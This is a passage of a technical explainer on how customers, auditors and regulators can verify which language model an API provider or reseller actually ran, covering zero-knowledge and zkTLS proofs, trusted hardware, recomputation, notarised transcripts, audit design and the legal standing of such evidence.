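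zkAgent uses both kinds of proof, but it applies TLS proofs to the outside services that an agent consults and not to the model. Suppose a travel agent program looks up a train timetable and recommends the 9:15. Three things have happened:

1. The model decided to look up the timetable.
2. The railway's website returned it.
3. The model read the timetable and chose a train.

The provider can prove that it ran the model's two steps with the committed weights. It can't prove how the railway's website computed the timetable, because that happened on somebody else's server. For that step, zkAgent uses a zkTLS proof that the website sent the timetable. If the provider runs the tool itself, as it might with a calculator, it can prove the tool's execution instead. zkAgent then joins these proofs into one.

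This uses each method for what it can prove. Proof of origin is enough to show the customer what timetable the railway published, though the timetable could still be wrong. Showing her what the model did with it requires proof of the computation.

On a real coding-assistant task, zkAgent took 99.74 seconds to produce the complete proof and 0.28 seconds to check it.

### Running the model again

Someone who has the weights can repeat the computation instead of relying on cryptography. Anyone with enough hardware could do this for an open model, but a closed model would require an auditor or regulator whom the developer trusts with the weights or gives supervised access to them.

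A checker can run the same prompt with the same seed and compare the answers, but the same weights often produce a different text when rerun, because of the same small variations in arithmetic that disturb log-probabilities. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. If a machine keeps three significant figures, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each small addition is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that can change from one run to the next.

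These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is picked. The model then continues a different text. Cai and colleagues compared providers using greedy decoding, in which the server always picks the most likely token and so uses no random numbers, and the outputs never matched across providers.

A provider could make exact repeats possible by recording the hardware, the software versions, the size of each batch and how it divided the model between chips. The checker would then have to recreate or simulate all of these conditions.

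The alternative is to allow for small differences. *TOPLOC*, published in 2025, has the provider save a compact summary of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations with the summary. Using a different model changes the numbers much more than rounding does. The check is much faster than generating the answer because the checker can process all the tokens together.

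The summary takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 1,000-token answer would need about 8 kilobytes. The full set of numbers from Llama-3.1-8B takes up 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens. In its experiments, *TOPLOC* detected every change to the model, the prompt or the precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

Those results don't cover a provider that lets heron-mini write the answer and then runs heron-large once over the finished text to get the right activations. This would save less money than running heron-mini alone, but could still cost less than generating the answer with heron-large. To catch it, the checker also has to test whether heron-large would have picked those tokens, using the seed or at least the tokens' probabilities.

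Recomputation convinces the person who does it, but everyone else has to trust that person unless they can repeat the check with public weights. They also need to know that the provider sent the answer the checker examined, which a notarised transcript can show.

### Comparing the methods

All of these methods depend on somebody having tied the committed weights to the model that the provider advertises. Beyond that, they differ in what they ask of the provider and of the reader:

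| Method | What it shows | What the provider has to do | Cost | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notarised session with attested TLS | Software that loads the committed weights sent this response | Run the model in a TEE and keep the TLS key there | 1 to 8% of throughput when well configured, plus the notarisation | The chip makers, the server's code and the notary |
| Receipt signed in a TEE | That software signed this request, response and model hash | Run the model in a TEE and sign each response | Similar, without the notarisation | The chip makers and the server's code |
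| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights give this answer to this prompt | Produce a proof | 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation with FlashProve | The proof system and the software that checks it |
| Recomputation | The answer fits the weights, within a margin for rounding | Give the checker access to the weights, and with *TOPLOC* save the activations | Up to one more run of the model | The checker, and the choice of margin |

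A provider could run every request on trusted hardware and generate zero-knowledge proofs only for disputed answers. It would have to store the prompt, the seed and the exact version of the weights for as long as customers might dispute an answer. If it deleted a model, it could not generate new proofs about that model's answers.

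## Which audits of provider claims can notarised transcripts support?

Few providers offer proofs that tie an answer to a set of weights, so an outside auditor usually has only the API's responses to work with. Notarising those responses is enough to answer some questions about a provider's claims and almost useless for others:

| Audit question | What a notarised transcript does | What else the auditor needs |
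|---|---|---|
| Did the API return this harmful or false output? | Settles it | The complete request and response, plus evidence of the facts if the complaint is that the answer is false |
| What model did the provider say it was? | Settles it | The provider's documentation for that identifier on that date |
| Did a reseller really fetch the answer from the first-party API? | Settles it, if the reseller notarises its own session with the first-party provider | A random string from the customer in the request, and an exact match with the answer she received |
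| Did behaviour change under one identifier? | Helps | Notarised answers from both dates with the same prompts and settings, and a statistical test |
| Did this benchmark score come from this API? | Helps | Transcripts for every question, the scoring method and a count of all the runs |
| Did the named weights run? | Hardly bears on it | Hardware attestation, a zero-knowledge proof, or a rerun by someone who has the weights |

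All of this assumes that the notary didn't collude with the prover.

A transcript that settles the first question shows only that the output occurred once. The model might give the same dangerous answer to one customer in ten or one in a million, so an auditor needs a sample to estimate the rate.

A system's behaviour can change while researchers are studying it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. Notarised answers from before and after would prove such a change, but not its cause.

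Benchmark scores are easy to inflate, even with genuine transcripts. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 200 questions right. Its score on a single run will typically be within a few points of 50 per cent, but the best of twenty runs will be about 57 per cent. Somebody who notarised all twenty runs and published only the best could back up every answer in it with a genuine transcript.

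### How a reseller can prove where it got an answer

A customer who buys heron-large through a reseller has to trust both the reseller and the provider. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a router ends the customer's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider. The customer therefore can't tell whether she received the provider's exact response or a substitute. Notarising her own session won't help, because the transcript covers only her connection to the reseller.

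The reseller has to notarise the other session, in which it is the client:

1. The customer sends the reseller her request, including a long random string that she has never used before.
2. The reseller forwards the request to `api.provider.example` in a session with a notary, and passes the answer back to her.
3. The reseller gives her the notary's attestation, the server's certificate, and the full request and response, with only its API key hidden.
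4. She makes the usual checks on the transcript. She also checks that it contains her exact request, including the random string, and the exact answer she received.

The random string stops the reseller from reusing a proof. Without it, the reseller could notarise one real answer to a common question, such as when the Tay Bridge collapsed, and show the same transcript to every customer who asks. If the API accepts labels on a request, the customer can put the string in a label, where the model is less likely to see it. Flores uses a random value from the customer for the same purpose in provider signatures.

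A reseller might have added an instruction such as "Answer in one sentence" to save money, or changed the sampling settings, so it should disclose the whole JSON request. Some changes are legitimate, and the customer can decide whether she minds them once she sees them. The response's usage figures also show how many tokens the provider counted, so she can check whether the reseller has overcharged her. A reseller may dislike disclosing these figures because they let her work out its profit margin.

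If the proof is valid, the customer no longer has to trust the reseller about where the answer came from, but she still has to trust the provider about which weights produced it. That is often all she wants, since she would have to trust the provider even if she bought from it directly. But the domain in the transcript must belong to the first-party provider. If it belongs to another reseller, she has to trust that reseller about where the answer came from.

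The customer can also act as the verifier, which removes the need for a notary. MPC-TLS suits this better than proxy mode if she lives in a country the provider doesn't serve. In proxy mode, her own computer would connect to the provider, which might refuse the connection.

#### Proving only some of the answers

Notarising every call would make a busy reseller much slower. The reseller could instead make ordinary calls and let customers demand proof of a few answers afterwards, as the broker in Pham and colleagues' ProxyGPT does with its volunteers. To prove an answer, the reseller would notarise a session that fetches the stored request and response from the provider. Customers must choose which answers to check only after receiving them, or the reseller could use the real model just for those.

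If the reseller had used a cheaper model elsewhere, the provider would have no record of the request. The reseller could then quickly send the request to heron-large and hope for the same wording, which would often work for an answer as short as "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879." The customer can catch this by checking the provider's `created` time, which would be later than when she received her answer.

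#### Which resellers would agree to this

An authorised reseller could offer such proofs as a selling point, but the operators of the shadow APIs that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited have good reasons not to. Official terms of service forbid reselling API keys, and 15 of the 17 services were run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves. A notarised transcript would contain the provider's `id` for the response, which the provider could use to find the reseller's account and close it.

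Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also saw several resellers display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. A badge doesn't show which model will answer the next request, because the reseller can change its supplier at any time. A proof tied to the customer's own request would be much better evidence.

Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, an alternative that needs no notary. It uses a trusted execution environment to run the part of the router that handles the text. The customer's software checks which program is running there before it sends anything, and that program can connect only to a fixed list of providers. This part of the router has 851 lines of code, few enough for outsiders to review, and adds about six milliseconds to a request. AEGIS covers every request and stops the reseller from reading the customer's prompts. But the customer has to trust the hardware, and AEGIS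 isn't designed to give her a record that would convince other people.

### Designing an audit that others can trust

An auditor who wants to make a general claim about a provider has to show that she didn't choose her evidence to fit it. Notarisation prevents her from inventing answers, but she could still pick prompts that favour her claim or leave out sessions that contradict it.

#### Fixing the prompts in advance

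Before the first session, the auditor should write down the prompts, the settings, the number of repeats, the accounts she will use, the notary, and the statistical test with its threshold. She then hashes this plan together with a random number and publishes the hash, ideally in a public log that records the date. After the audit she reveals the plan, and anyone can check whether she followed it.

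Publishing only the hash also hides the prompts from the provider. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the queries before it has to answer any. The auditor should therefore send her prompts one at a time, mixed with other traffic.

Even with a fixed plan, she could choose unfair prompts. She could privately try 10,000 questions on heron-large, find the 200 it handles worst, and commit to those. To rule this out, she can commit to all 10,000 and use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable random numbers at set times, to select the 200. If the plan specifies a future beacon value, she can't know which questions will be selected.

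#### Counting every session

An auditor whose plan calls for 200 sessions could run 400 and publish the half that suits her. To prevent this, the notary named in the plan can number each of her sessions and publish the total. With MPC-TLS, it can do this without learning which server she contacted or what she asked.

The notary has to count each session when it starts. In MPC-TLS the prover reads the response before the notary signs anything, so she could abandon the session if she disliked the answer. If the notary counted only completed sessions, there would be no record of the ones she abandoned.

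Some sessions will fail for innocent reasons, such as a dropped connection. The safest rule is to count missing results against whatever the auditor is trying to prove. Suppose she planned 200 sessions and published 120 transcripts, 30 of which contain a dangerous answer. The evidence supports a rate of at least 15 per cent in the planned sample, not the 25 per cent found in the published transcripts, because the 80 missing answers may all have been harmless.

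She can still make as many unnotarised calls as she likes, but they won't let her replace a bad result, because each notarised session produces a new answer that she can't choose.

#### Preventing reuse

*VET Your Agent* acknowledges that its system can't stop an agent's operator from presenting an old proof as a new one, and suggests adding timestamps or values from a randomness beacon. An auditor can put the latest beacon value in each request, which proves that the session took place after the beacon published that value. If she also includes the planned session's number, she can't count one transcript as two sessions in the sample.

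These strings could identify the request as part of an audit, so a label is again a better place for them than the prompt. If the API has no labels, she can use the random value to choose ordinary details of the prompt, such as names and dates, and publish the rule for choosing them.

#### Using several accounts

A provider might treat some customers worse, for example by sending requests from those on cheap plans to a smaller model. If it did this to one account in ten, an auditor with a single account would probably miss it. A random sample of five accounts would have a 41 per cent chance of including an affected one, and a sample of 29 would have a 95 per cent chance. The auditor would also need enough answers from each account to notice the difference.

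The best accounts for an audit belong to real customers in different countries and on different plans. A batch of new accounts would look suspicious to the provider, whose terms might also forbid one person from opening them.

#### Repeating the checks

An audit describes the API only during the period it covers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who rely on an unofficial API test it throughout their study, daily or every few thousand requests. They also advise recording the endpoint's full address, the model version, the access dates and the price. A notarised session provides independent evidence of the address, the date and the model the service named.

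#### Dishonest auditors

The auditor may also be working for the provider. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that acts through a colluding auditor. Cryptographic proofs can show that an auditor did the calculations correctly, but not that she started from the model's real answers. For a model API, notarised transcripts would show that the answers were real. They wouldn't show whether the provider gave a friendly auditor special treatment, so more than one group should do the audit.

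### When the provider recognises the auditor

Special treatment can mislead honest auditors too. A provider that normally serves heron-mini could send an auditor's requests to heron-large. Every transcript would be genuine, and every statistical test would correctly indicate that heron-large had answered. The audit would clear a dishonest provider, which would have spent very little on the deception.

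Godinot and colleagues describe a case of this kind outside language models. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its advertising library for scams, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. This made the problem look smaller than it was. Because audited companies can react this way, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't alert or contact the sellers they were testing during the audit.

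Sometimes a provider needs to change only a few answers. Godinot and colleagues study audits that compare how often a yes-or-no model says yes to two groups of people. If the smaller group has $n_{\min}$ people in the audit, the true gap is $d$ and the law allows a gap of $\varepsilon$, the provider has to change at least

$$(d - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

answers, rounded up. With 200 people in each group and a gap one percentage point over the limit, two changed answers out of 400 are enough.

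The auditor can include canaries, which are questions whose normal answers she already knows, perhaps because she asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. Suppose the provider alters $m$ of $n$ answers, the audit contains $k$ canaries, and each has a chance $q$ of going unrecognised. The chance of catching the provider is

$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

With 40 canaries and $q$ at 80 per cent, the auditor has an 80 per cent chance of catching a provider that alters 20 of 400 answers, but only a 15 per cent chance if it alters two. Canaries also work less well for language models because their answers normally vary.

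#### What the provider can see in each mode

In proxy mode, the provider sees the verifier's IP address, so it could easily recognise a notary that serves many auditors from a few addresses.

In MPC-TLS, the provider sees the prover's address, which could belong to any customer. According to TLSNotary, the server can't detect this mode, but a model API provider may be able to. It could look for clients that offer only TLS 1.2 and ask for an uncompressed response and a closed connection, then route their requests to the better model.

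Hiding the address has limited use in either mode because every request contains an API key that identifies the account. The prompts may also reveal the auditor, especially if they come from a well-known benchmark.

If the provider stores responses, a better defence is for the auditor to make an ordinary call and notarise the stored copy later. The provider then has no sign, when it chooses a model, that anyone will notarise the result. If it altered the stored copy afterwards, the auditor would notice that it no longer matched the answer she received, but she couldn't prove this to anyone else.

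#### Hiding the audit in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues suggest another approach for cases where a regulator can require the provider to cooperate. The provider answers a large set of questions, and the auditor reads only some of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching items from a database without revealing which ones. Because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor reads, it has to falsify many more of them to be sure of passing, which makes detection more likely.

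At the prices used for the sample call, 10,000 extra answers to similarly short questions would cost less than $7. But the provider would know that they were all for an audit, so it could still use heron-large for every one. The auditor would have to compare the results with answers that ordinary customers had received.

### What a transcript adds to a complaint

Suppose a customer believes that a host has been selling heron-mini as heron-large. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A complaint under it has to show that the host made a claim that was likely to mislead customers and that mattered to their decisions. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the host meant to deceive anyone. EU law also prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, with separate directives for sales to consumers and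 advertising to businesses.

A notarised transcript proves that the host claimed a particular model produced each response the customer bought. The host's advertising might also prove that it made this claim, but the `model` field links the claim to a particular response. The customer still needs separate evidence that the claim was false, and a court or regulator can use the response's `id` to identify which of the host's records to demand. The difference in price between the claimed model and the one actually used helps to show that the claim mattered.

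Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reason similarly. They use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model but its answers match the fingerprint of another, and they say that this doesn't establish the operator's intent.

#### Electronic records in court

American federal courts don't require cryptographic proof of what a website showed. According to Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, a witness can usually authenticate a web page by testifying that she typed in the address and saw the page, and that the printout matches it. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has allowed a qualified person's written certificate to replace this testimony. The judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find the record authentic, and the jury decides whether it is.

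A customer could therefore probably get an ordinary log of the API call admitted as evidence if she swore that it was accurate. Notarisation would be most useful afterwards, if the provider told the jury that she had edited the log. Without it, the jury would have to weigh her word against the provider's.

To be admitted as evidence, a record must meet other conditions besides authenticity. For example, it must be relevant and satisfy the rule against hearsay. The hearsay rule is unlikely to protect the provider here, because a party's own statements generally don't count as hearsay when its opponent uses them against it.

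A court would still need someone to explain the notarisation. An essay in the Texas Law Review, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 about a rule for authenticating evidence by showing that a process produces accurate results. The court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in twelve cases. Thirteen opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as a way to authenticate the evidence.

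In one of the failures, a court refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their origins or reliability. In another, a court found that records of a delivery truck's movements weren't self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the accuracy of the system. A notary's certificate should therefore explain how MPC-TLS works, which version of the software ran, and who controlled the signing key. The notary should also expect questions about past vulnerabilities and security audits.

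A proposed Rule 707 would set stricter standards for AI-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert. It is meant for cases where a party relies on the AI's output as a reliable finding. A customer who sues over a false answer isn't asking the court to believe it, so the rule probably wouldn't affect her transcript. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the responsible committee sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026, and the Texas Law Review essay says that the rule can't take effect before December 2029.

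#### Electronic seals in Europe

An electronic seal is a type of digital signature, roughly an organisation's equivalent of a personal signature. Under the current EU law, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 35 Legal effects of electronic seals*, a court can't reject a seal as evidence solely because it is electronic. A qualified seal, which must meet stricter technical requirements, also creates a presumption that the sealed data is intact and that its stated origin is correct. The UK's version of the law has the same two rules, as the British government's page on *Electronic seals* shows.

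If a notary used a qualified seal, a court would presume that the attestation came from the notary and that nobody had altered it. The court wouldn't presume that the provider had sent the response, because the seal belongs to the notary. The customer would still have to persuade the court that the notary was honest and the protocol sound. If the provider put its own qualified seal on its responses, the court would presume that the provider had sent them.

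#### Access for regulators

Godinot and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act, Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act increasingly require outside assessment of high-risk AI systems. The AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and to request access to them through an API or other technical means, including source code. An inspector with that access could investigate which weights ran.

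No reported court decision appears to have relied on a TLSNotary or other zkTLS proof. The known projects that notarised model responses come from academic researchers and companies that build tools for AI agents, and none was an audit by a regulator or official evaluator.

In its own tests, a regulator could act as the verifier, as TLSNotary recommends, instead of relying on a notary. It could ask ordinary customers to query the API from their own accounts over MPC-TLS, with the regulator's computer taking part in each session. It could then compare the answers the customers received with those the provider gave the regulator's inspectors, to test directly for the kind of special treatment that Meta gave the Japanese regulators' searches.
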